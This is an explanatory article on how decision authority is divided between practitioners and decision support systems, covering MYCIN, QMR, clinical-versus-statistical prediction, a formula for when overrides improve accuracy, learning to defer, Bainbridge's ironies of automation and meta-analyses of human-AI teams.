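# Human-AI collaboration and the decision authority practitioners keep over automated systems

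## How decisions are divided between practitioners and machines

In human-AI collaboration, a trained professional and a computer system both contribute to a decision about a particular case, such as a diagnosis, a bail ruling or a benefit claim. The professional, called the practitioner, is responsible for the decision and may be a doctor, nurse, judge, caseworker or pilot. The software, called a decision support system, gives the practitioner a recommendation, score or alert. Researchers have built such systems for medicine since the 1970s, and courts, child protection agencies and benefits offices later adopted their own, usually on the promise that the practitioner would keep decision authority. Decision authority is the power to decide what is done in a case, including the power to reject what the system proposes.

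MYCIN, an early Stanford program, advised doctors on antibiotics but left the decision to them. Its opening screen, preserved in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, described a program meant "to advise". Van Melle's chapter *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces a sample consultation from 1977 about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. After some fifty questions, the program printed its preferred therapy, gentamicin every eight hours for ten days, with a comment that the dose should change in kidney failure. A doctor who suspected early kidney damage that no laboratory result yet showed could have chosen another treatment, because MYCIN could only print text. Acting against a system's recommendation, or dismissing its alert, is an override, and this one would have placed no burden on the doctor. Who decides is less clear when the doctor has twenty seconds,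 has to file a report to disagree, or knows that the program has outscored specialists.

### How MYCIN worked, and why nobody used it

MYCIN was a rule-based system whose advice followed from about 500 if-then rules written by people. Under Rule 36, if an organism is Gram-negative (as shown by a staining test that sorts bacteria by their cell walls), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

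The program worked backwards from a goal. To choose a drug, it needed the organism's identity, so it retrieved every rule that concluded something about identity, including Rule 36. To apply Rule 36, it needed the organism's stain, shape and oxygen requirement, and it treated each of these as a smaller goal with its own rules. When no rule could supply a fact, the program asked the doctor, and if the doctor did not know, it ignored the rule that needed the fact. One rule's conclusion could also be another rule's premise. Rule 60, which appears in *Details of the Consultation System*, takes Rule 36's conclusion, "the organism is *Bacteroides*", as its premise and concludes with a recommendation.

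Every fact in MYCIN had a certainty factor between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). For a rule with several conditions, MYCIN took the lowest of their factors and multiplied it by the strength of the rule. If the stain and shape are certain but the doctor is only 0.8 sure about the oxygen, Rule 36, which has a strength of 0.6, yields 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Two rules that supported the same conclusion with strengths *x* and *y* combined as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so 0.6 and 0.4 gave 0.76. Certainty factors are not probabilities, and those for competing conclusions can add up to more than 1. In one exchange that van Melle prints, the same organism had a factor of 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.7 for *Bacteroides*.

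Whenever the program asked a question, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted it, and could repeat the command to trace the reasoning back towards the original goal. When asked why it had excluded streptococcus, the program cited the relevant rule and the clause that had failed, which required the organism to be round. A doctor who disagreed with the advice could therefore find the exact step to dispute.

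In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious-disease specialists, a fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

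| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases with a treatable pathogen left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treating physicians | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (mean) | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

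MYCIN ranked first with 52 acceptable ratings, two more than the best faculty member. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample, and the raters disagreed considerably. In one case, MYCIN and four of the raters chose penicillin alone, while the other four raters wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN down. Because each prescriber worked alone and no doctor had MYCIN's advice, the study compares the program with specialists but does not show how well they would have done together.

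Hospitals never used MYCIN routinely. Its developers gave mostly mundane reasons in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. They thought physicians were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics and felt no need for advice. Using the program meant finding a free terminal, logging on and typing answers, many of them laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could last thirty minutes to an hour. The program also controlled the dialogue, so a doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait for the question. Staff departures, thin funding and the developers' own wish to move on also contributed. Active work ended in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made the rules badly out of date. The developers never ran a clinical trial to test their prediction that doctors would reject MYCIN.

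Their next system, ONCOCIN, went into limited use at Stanford's oncology clinic in May 1981. It replaced a form that doctors already had to complete by hand. Using it took five to seven minutes, and doctors could modify the chemotherapy plan before accepting it.

### The Greek oracle and its alternatives

A group at the University of Pittsburgh had a similar experience on a larger scale with INTERNIST-1, a program they began in 1971 to diagnose cases across all of general internal medicine. The physician entered a complete case and then watched the program work through it, which took 60 to 90 minutes in all, according to Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects*. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the physician gives the system the whole case and receives an answer. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek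 Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, concluded that this model was one reason diagnostic systems had found so little acceptance. As Miller later put it, few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when a case is difficult, and they usually need help with only part of it.

The replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on a personal computer and answered narrower questions in seconds or minutes. One of its functions took a physician's suspected diagnosis and returned ranked lists of findings the diagnosis explained, findings it should have produced but that were absent, and findings worth checking next. The redesign gave physicians more control, but Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, still conceded that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, although simple ones had become common.

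Consultation, as in MYCIN, and criticism of the practitioner's own plan, as in QMR, both leave the first move to the practitioner. With an alert, the software moves first. It interrupts, for instance when a prescription clashes with a recorded allergy, and the practitioner has to dismiss the warning to continue. Scoring systems give a case a number without explicitly recommending a decision. A judge may see a defendant's risk of reoffending next to the file, and the number still influences the judge. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a joint analysis by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, note that a high score directs attention to evidence that fits it. Making people think about the case first partly counters this, but they like the system less.

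Sorting goes further because the software determines which cases a person reviews. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, a model outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. A person chooses when the set holds several answers, but a single answer takes effect without a practitioner reviewing or approving the case, which makes the model an autonomous system for those cases.

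These arrangements can be compared by what happens if the practitioner does nothing. Under consultation the practitioner's own plan goes ahead, whereas an autonomous system's output takes effect unless a practitioner who disagrees notices in time and steps in.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens supplied the standard vocabulary for such differences in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. They rated the automation of decisions and actions on a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4, roughly MYCIN's level, it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time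 for a veto before acting, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. A system can be highly automated at one stage and much less so at the next. For example, software that marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding automates much of the analysis but may leave the decision entirely to the radiologist.

### Models that learn from data

Most current systems contain no rules written by people. A learned model begins as a formula with adjustable numbers, sometimes many millions of them, and a training procedure adjusts these until the outputs match the known answers in a large collection of past cases. Experts don't have to put their knowledge into words, which suits tasks like reading scans, where they struggle to say what they see. But this makes it harder for practitioners to disagree with the system, because they have no written rule to inspect, only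 a score and perhaps an after-the-fact estimate of which inputs affected it. Accuracy also depends on new patients resembling those in the training data, and it can decline unnoticed when equipment, populations or record-keeping change.

A language model is trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next piece of a text. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. MYCIN's developers avoided free text because computers of the time handled it poorly, but a single language model can take a doctor's notes as written and cover every specialty. It can also give reasons in fluent prose when asked. MYCIN's explanations displayed the rules it had actually applied, whereas a language model's explanation is more generated text, which may or may not match the computation behind the recommendation. A language model can also give different answers to the same question.

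### Formal and effective authority

More automation shifts the practitioner's job from doing the work to supervising it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had small groups of psychologists and computer scientists check the marks an AI system had given to student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

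These checkers had formal authority, the decision authority that a law, policy or job description assigns. Their instructions said that university regulations required a human to verify the marks. But they largely lacked effective authority, the decision authority a person can use in practice, given their information, time, skill and freedom from penalty.

Sterz and colleagues offer the most explicit account of what the effective kind requires. Oversight, on their definition, is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions:

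- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see that something is going wrong and what would help. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work so dull that attention drifts.
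- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and no competing role or interest pulls the other way.

Their definition of moral responsibility requires all of the first three, so it would be unfair to blame someone who lacked any of them. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports support from an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern how overseers feel and do not show how well they oversee.

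Ordinary work pressures can undermine the four conditions even when the job description stays the same. Practitioners who have only a few seconds per warning lose epistemic access, and in extreme cases they also lose causal power because the chance to intervene has passed. Having to report every override may make them more careful, or it may teach them to accept outputs they doubt because they cannot write up a good reason for overriding them. A system that is nearly always right also creates a risk, because practitioners can reasonably attend to other things. This encourages automation bias, which means accepting a wrong output or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice even when the person knows it is more accurate than their own judgment. Over years, regular use of a system may also cause deskilling,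 the loss of unaided ability, which would weaken the knowledge needed for good overrides.

Sterz and colleagues define a concept without specifying how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" in a given job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add an organisational point in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. A radiologist can correct the report on her screen, but if the software makes the same mistake every week, developers have the power to retrain it, and a compliance officer may have the power to insist that they do. A hospital can grant authority over the case without authority over the system, or vice versa. Gaube and colleagues warn most sharply about oversight that makes people responsible for harm they lack the power to prevent.

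### Two rival claims

How much authority a practitioner should have depends partly on what that authority achieves. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards: the person takes over when the system fails, the person catches its errors, or the person and the system together outperform either alone. The third is complementarity, which some papers call synergy. It is easily confused with augmentation, where the person does better with the system than without it. If a doctor is right in 70% of cases, a program in 90%, and the doctor using the program in 80%, the result is augmentation but not complementarity. A vendor could truthfully advertise the doctor's improvement, even though patients would have been better off with the program alone.

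Some argue that a practitioner and a system make the best decisions together. They expect people to recognise unusual cases and bring in ethical and social considerations that the software lacks, while the software supplies consistency and recall. Others argue that a good enough system decides best without human intervention. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often buy these systems because human judgment is fallible, then appoint the same fallible humans to correct them. The dispute is over cases in which the practitioner and the system disagree. An override helps when the system is wrong and does harm when the system is right and the practitioner is wrong, so the value of a right to overrule depends on how well the practitioner can tell those cases apart.

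## When the power to overrule a system improves decisions in theory

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas decades before MYCIN. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota asked which of two methods predicts better from the same facts. A parole board or a psychiatrist, for example, has a file on a person and has to predict one of a few outcomes, such as whether the person will reoffend. With the clinical method, they think about the file, perhaps discuss it with colleagues, and form a judgment. With the statistical method, they put the facts through a fixed rule based on how past cases turned out.

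### Clinicians against formulas

By 1954, about 20 studies had compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's, and the formula did at least as well in every one (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). In a 1943 study, for example, college counsellors predicted new students' grades. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both, plus other test scores, an eight-page form about each student's background, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

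The largest early collection of such studies is a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. It found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Grove and Meehl had already published a count from the same analysis, in which 64 of 136 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed little difference and 8 favoured the clinicians. Small differences didn't count for either side, so a formula that was right 60% of the time counted as better only if the clinicians were right about 50% of the time or less. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and clinicians with more experience did hardly any better against the formula.

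These studies compared clinicians with formulas, so they don't show how well clinicians would have done after seeing the formula's answer. To keep the comparisons fair, Grove also left out studies in which each side had information that the other lacked, and some in which clinicians could decline to predict the hardest cases. A person and a system might complement each other most under those conditions.

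Many practitioners objected that they used both equations and their own judgment, so comparing the two was pointless. Grove and Meehl reply that nobody can use both when they conflict. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do poorly, the school still has to admit or reject him.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) argues that formulas win almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. Among people whose files contain the same facts, a share *q* go on to reoffend. If a forecaster gives each of them a probability *p* of reoffending, and the loss is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), the average loss is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best forecast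 is therefore the group's rate, which is what a statistical table estimates. If 30 of 100 such people reoffend, a forecaster who gives everyone a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.21. One who names 30 people as certain to reoffend, but picks them no better than chance, has an expected loss of 0.42.

The proof assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and Recht warns that real formulas go out of date quickly. It also assumes that the clinician and the formula have the same facts, so a clinician who knows something not in the file can beat the formula.

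### The broken leg

Meehl gave a famous example of such a fact. A table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table and predict that he will stay home.

The broken leg justifies an override because the table omits it and it is strong enough evidence to reverse the prediction. A 90% chance that the professor goes out means odds of 9 to 1. A new fact makes staying home more likely only if it is more than nine times as likely on a Friday when he stays home as on a Friday when he goes out. A broken leg easily passes that test. A head cold might be only twice as likely on the Fridays he stays home, which would reduce the odds of his going out to 9 to 2. He would still go out 82% of the time, so overriding the table because of the cold would usually be wrong.

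People see too many exceptions like the broken leg because almost every case has something unusual about it, and most unusual facts, like the cold, are much weaker evidence. A practitioner may have a convincing explanation of why such a fact matters without knowing whether it doubles the odds or multiplies them by fifty. Feedback is often poor too, because people remember the exceptions they got right more easily than the ones they got wrong. The counsellors' interviews must have turned up plenty of apparently relevant facts about individual students, but their predictions were still no better than the formula's.

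Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice things that formulas miss. He proposed that when a clinician says a case is different, someone should record the prediction and later check how often such predictions come true. In this respect, he wrote, "always the actuary will have the final word". If the clinician's record on these cases is worse than the actuarial table's, people should ignore the clinician's sense that the cases are special.

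### The condition for a useful override

The same reasoning gives a general test for the power to overrule. Let *a* be the system's accuracy. The practitioner reviews every output, corrects a share *c* of the system's errors, and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct outputs. The corrections add (1 − *a*)*c* to the accuracy and the wrong overrides subtract *aw*, so

team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*.

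Overriding therefore helps only if *c*/*w* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*). For a system that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.90/0.10 = 9, the same number as in the professor's case. An override is evidence that the system is wrong, and that evidence has to be strong enough to outweigh the system's record of being right.

Suppose a practitioner corrects half of the system's errors (*c* = 0.50) and overturns 8% of its correct outputs (*w* = 0.08), so *c*/*w* is 6.25. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

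| System's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Accuracy with overrides | *c*/*w* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 125 | 60 | 81.5% | 3 |
| 90% | 50 | 72 | 87.8% | 9 |
| 97% | 15 | 78 | 90.7% | about 32 |

The practitioner is equally good at spotting errors in all three rows. Overriding stops helping when the system's accuracy passes about 86%, because there are fewer errors left to correct and more correct outputs to overturn by mistake. With a 97% accurate system, a practitioner who still caught half the errors would have to overturn fewer than 1.6% of the correct outputs to improve decisions overall.

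With only two possible answers, overriding raises accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In the table, the share of correct overrides is 68% in the first row, 41% in the second and 16% in the third. Hospitals and other organisations that record overrides can try to measure this share, but they need a way to find out whether each override was right.

The formula also shows why practitioners should not override the system every time they disagree with it. If they do, the final answer is always their own, and the team is only as accurate as the practitioner alone. A doctor who is right 80% of the time and always overrides a 90% accurate system would lower the accuracy of the final decisions to 80%. To reach complementarity, the doctor has to accept the system's answer in some disagreements and override it in others.

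So far every mistake has counted the same, but missing a bleed on a head scan is much worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan. If each error the practitioner corrects is *k* times as harmful as each error the practitioner introduces, overriding helps when *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*) divided by *k*. Suppose a missed bleed is five times as harmful as a false alarm, and that in the 90% row all 50 corrections are bleeds the software missed and all 72 wrong overrides are false alarms. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the corrections prevent 250 units and the wrong overrides add 72, so the radiologist should keep overriding even though accuracy falls.

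The opposite can happen in the 75% row. If the radiologist clears 125 false alarms but dismisses 60 real bleeds, accuracy rises but so does total harm, because the overrides prevent 125 units of harm and add 300. In practice, overrides go in both directions, and each direction has its own *c* and *w*. A hospital might reasonably let radiologists add a finding freely but require a second opinion before they dismiss one.

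### What lets practitioners catch errors

The most straightforward advantage a person can have is information the system lacks. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of a program that receives only a chest X-ray, while the doctor can also read the patient's medical records. The records may contain a single fact that justifies overruling the program, or at least several facts that together justify it.

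Practitioners can also help without extra information if their errors do not coincide with the system's. If a doctor is right in 80% of all cases and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the doctor will also be right in 80% of the cases the system gets wrong. If both struggle with the same faint scans, the doctor may be right in only 20% of the cases the system gets wrong, and *c* cannot be higher than 20%.

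Even when errors differ, almost any fixed rule for settling disagreements can make decisions worse. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider two or more predictors with calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they rate at 70% happen 70% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate predictor, unless the rule essentially always follows the same predictor.

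An invented example with 150 patients shows how following the more confident of two judges can reduce accuracy. A doctor and a program each put every patient's chance of disease at either 90% or 40%. Both give 90% to 90 patients, who all have the disease, and 40% to another 40, half of whom have it. They disagree about the last 20, with each giving the higher figure for ten of them, and none of the 20 has the disease. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each alone is right about 120 patients, or 80%. Because 90% is a firmer prediction than 40%, following the more confident one means predicting disease in all 20 disagreements, which is wrong every time and leaves only 110 patients correctly judged, or 73%. Following the less confident one would give 130. Which rule is better depends on how the errors overlap, and that cannot be worked out from the probabilities alone.

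The theorem leaves room for cautious overrides. Peng and colleagues suggest a model with guarantees in which one party corrects only the other's "obvious" errors, as in the broken-leg example. If practitioners step in only when they are nearly certain, *w* stays close to zero and even a small *c* is worth having.

Practitioners can also improve decisions by overruling a system only where it is weak. Suppose a program is 97% accurate overall but only 60% accurate on the 50 scans in every 1,000 that come from a new machine. On those scans the threshold for *c*/*w* is 1.5, compared with 32 across all scans. The practitioner from the table, with a ratio of 6.25, would raise accuracy on them from 60% to about 75%. Using the same authority on all 1,000 scans would lower overall accuracy. Practitioners therefore need to know that the program is less accurate on the new machine's scans, which an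 average accuracy figure does not show.

### Dividing the cases

In all the arrangements above, the practitioner looks at every case. The alternative is to let the system decide some cases and pass on the rest. This can improve decisions if the system is better at easy cases and the doctor is better at hard ones. Suppose that in 800 easy cases the system is right 95% of the time and the doctor 90%, while in 200 hard cases the system is right 60% of the time and the doctor 85%. The system alone gets 880 cases right and the doctor alone gets 890. If the system decides the easy cases and the doctor decides the hard ones, they get 930 right, and the doctor reads only 200 cases. Some schemes for sorting mammograms use a similar idea.

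Learning to defer trains a system to make this division. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing it. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes a version with two learned parts.

1. Developers collect past cases, each with the correct answer and the answer that the expert gave.
2. They train a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer.
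3. In training, a case adds to the total cost if whoever answers it is wrong. Developers can also add a fixed charge for consulting the expert, as in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023).
4. When a new case arrives, the rejector in effect compares the expert's chance of being right with the classifier's. It passes the case on if the expert's advantage is worth the charge.

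Suppose the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for consulting an expert, who has a 90% chance of being right. The expected penalty for asking the expert is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the classifier has an 85% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.15, so the classifier handles the case. If it has a 60% chance, its expected penalty is 0.4, so the case goes to the expert. Developers cannot easily train a system to minimise these penalties directly, because a count of mistakes changes in jumps. They therefore minimise a smoother substitute, and much of the research is about proving that this leads to the same division of cases.

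When cases are divided between a person and a system, the two never combine what they know about a single case, as they can in a joint decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the machine sees one feature and the expert another. However the cases are divided, accuracy is 50%, but a predictor that uses both features does better. In a more extreme hypothetical case, a drug harms patients who have exactly one of two traits, and all four combinations are equally common. The program can see the first trait and the doctor the second. Neither can do better than chance, however the patients are divided. If the doctor told the program about the second trait, the program could be right every time.

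Practitioners can therefore contribute by supplying observations instead of verdicts. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 formula that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 inputs were psychiatrists' impressions. Among patients who recovered fully, the formula was right in about 90% of cases and the psychiatric staff in about 52%. The psychiatrists had made useful observations but were worse than the formula at combining them.

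Learning to defer sorts cases between the program and a person, so the program acts autonomously on the cases it keeps, such as the 800 easy ones above. In the X-ray example, the rejector uses only the X-ray to decide whether to keep or defer a case. If the X-ray looks easy but the medical records contain a decisive fact, the program will keep the case and nobody will read the records. Having a doctor review every case would catch some of these cases, but it would take more of the doctor's time and lead to some wrong overrides.

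The standard method also assumes that the expert's ability never changes, as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out. That assumption is doubtful if the system does most of the work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short article about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

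Operators who take over from an automated system need skills they haven't been using while it ran. An experienced operator changes the output of a plant with a few smooth actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Without practice, experienced operators gradually start to perform like beginners. They also find it harder to recall what they know about the plant, because people remember best what they use often. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to step in suddenly can't prepare this way, and by then something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

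Monitoring the system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

She goes further and argues that the monitor may have an "impossible task". If an organisation installs a computer because it decides better and faster than people do, a person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. This argument is strongest when the person and the computer have the same information. But a nurse who can see that the patient is not the one on the screen knows the output is wrong without repeating the computer's calculation.

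The calculations above kept *c* fixed while *a* rose, but Bainbridge's argument implies that *c* may fall as *a* rises, because a more accurate system gives the practitioner less practice. That would make the override condition even harder to meet. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 97% and the practitioner, now out of practice, catches 30% of errors instead of 50%. The share of correct outputs the practitioner can wrongly overturn and still break even falls from 5.6% to about 0.9%. Bainbridge similarly concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

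She suggested several remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of hiding a developing problem. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. When a failure leaves only seconds to respond, the response should be automatic. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that some of the usual remedies, including training and written procedures, can also make the problem worse.

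It is unclear how far this applies outside control rooms. Bainbridge reasoned from studies of operators and pilots, who often have to act quickly on a process that keeps moving. A doctor reviewing a scan can usually stop and think, and Bainbridge says people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. Many doctors also still treat patients without the system. Researchers would have to measure whether doctors lose skill, and how much.

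### Disputed goals and unknown answers

The override formula assumes that someone can eventually say which answer was right. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible outcomes, and thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended ones. A treatment plan for a patient with several illnesses may have no single correct version, in which case *a*, *c* and *w* have no clear values.

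Sometimes a right answer exists, but the decision prevents anyone from observing it. If a program recommends releasing a defendant and the judge keeps him in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have come back for trial. Estimates of *w* based on released defendants therefore come from a group that judges selected. The system's accuracy can be uncertain for a related reason. Grove and Meehl concede that the same patient belongs to many groups, each with a different recovery rate, and that choosing the right group is a real problem.

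People may also disagree about the goal. Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending but disagree about whether to release him, because they weigh his liberty and public safety differently. They disagree about *k*, how bad one mistake is relative to the other. Data on past cases do not include this value. Recht argues that the choice of measure largely determines which method performs better, and that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits the measure leaves out.

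Grove and Meehl partly answer practitioners who say their job is to help people, not to predict what will happen to them. Choosing a treatment or a sentence still depends on predicting its effects, and a humane goal does not make a bad prediction more accurate. But accepting a formula's prediction is different from accepting its recommendation. A judge could accept a 30% risk estimate and still decide whether to release someone, because the formula cannot determine how much risk is enough to keep a person in jail.

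## Experiments comparing people, systems and the two together

An experiment on complementarity needs to score the person alone, the system alone, and the person using the system on the same task. Many studies leave out the system's own score, so they can show that the system improves the person's performance (augmentation) but not that the two together outperform either one alone (complementarity).

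In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed experiments that measured how well people alone, AI systems alone and the two together performed. Their meta-analysis covers papers published from January 2020 to June 2023, so it describes an earlier generation of systems. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74. Each paper had to report an original experiment in which a person and an AI system worked on a task together, give numerical scores for all three conditions, and include enough detail to calculate how widely scores varied. The 74 papers described 106 experiments, which produced 370 effect sizes because many tested several versions of a task or used several measures. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay.

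### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team scored about 2.3 points lower than the person or system it was compared with. In the table, augmentation compares the team with the person alone, and complementarity compares it with the person alone or the system alone, whichever scored better.

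| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all experiments | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Complementarity, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Complementarity, person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Complementarity, system better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Complementarity, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Complementarity, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

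People did a good deal better with a system than without one, but on average the team did worse than its better member alone. The figure for augmentation, the gain over people working alone, may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing a benefit to people were more likely to be published, and they did not correct for this. They found no such signs for complementarity, the comparison with the better member, and that result stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when they removed any single experiment or paper.

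Almost 98% of the variation in the complementarity results came from differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular team. It is more useful to know which teams gained and which lost.

One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. Before answering, participants saw each case with the AI's prediction and sometimes a note on how accurate the AI was for cases of that type. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, little better than chance, and people with the AI were right 69% of the time. When the task was to classify images of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%.

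The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks, so overrides improved accuracy only if people corrected its errors at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they overturned its correct answers. People easily met this condition with the birds, where they raised accuracy to 90% and so must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. They didn't meet it with the reviews, where their overrides caused a net loss of four correct answers in every hundred.

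Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but the data also fit another explanation. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In those systems, the stronger partner decided only when the person was better alone than the AI. The difference in results between cases where the person was better and cases where the AI was better may therefore have as much to do with who decided as with people's skill at recognising bad advice. Too few experiments let the AI make the final decision to separate the two explanations.

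Much of the research has studied the effect of showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. Neither made a significant difference on average, but the type of task did. Teams lost accuracy on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and seemed to gain on creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, so that gain could be chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that a person can hand over to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI beforehand. Their average effect was 0.22, with an interval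 from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the task helped or hurt.

In the published referee reports on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, one reviewer of an early draft objected that average accuracy does not capture rare, serious errors, and that worries about such errors are why people stay involved in bail decisions and radiology. In the final paper, Vaccaro and colleagues agree that a person who prevents these errors may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate overall. They recommend weighting each error by its severity, but many of the experiments they pooled counted every error equally.

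### Clinicians with AI

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed data from 52 clinical studies and found much the same. AI improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI rarely did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. Clinicians also benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgment first.

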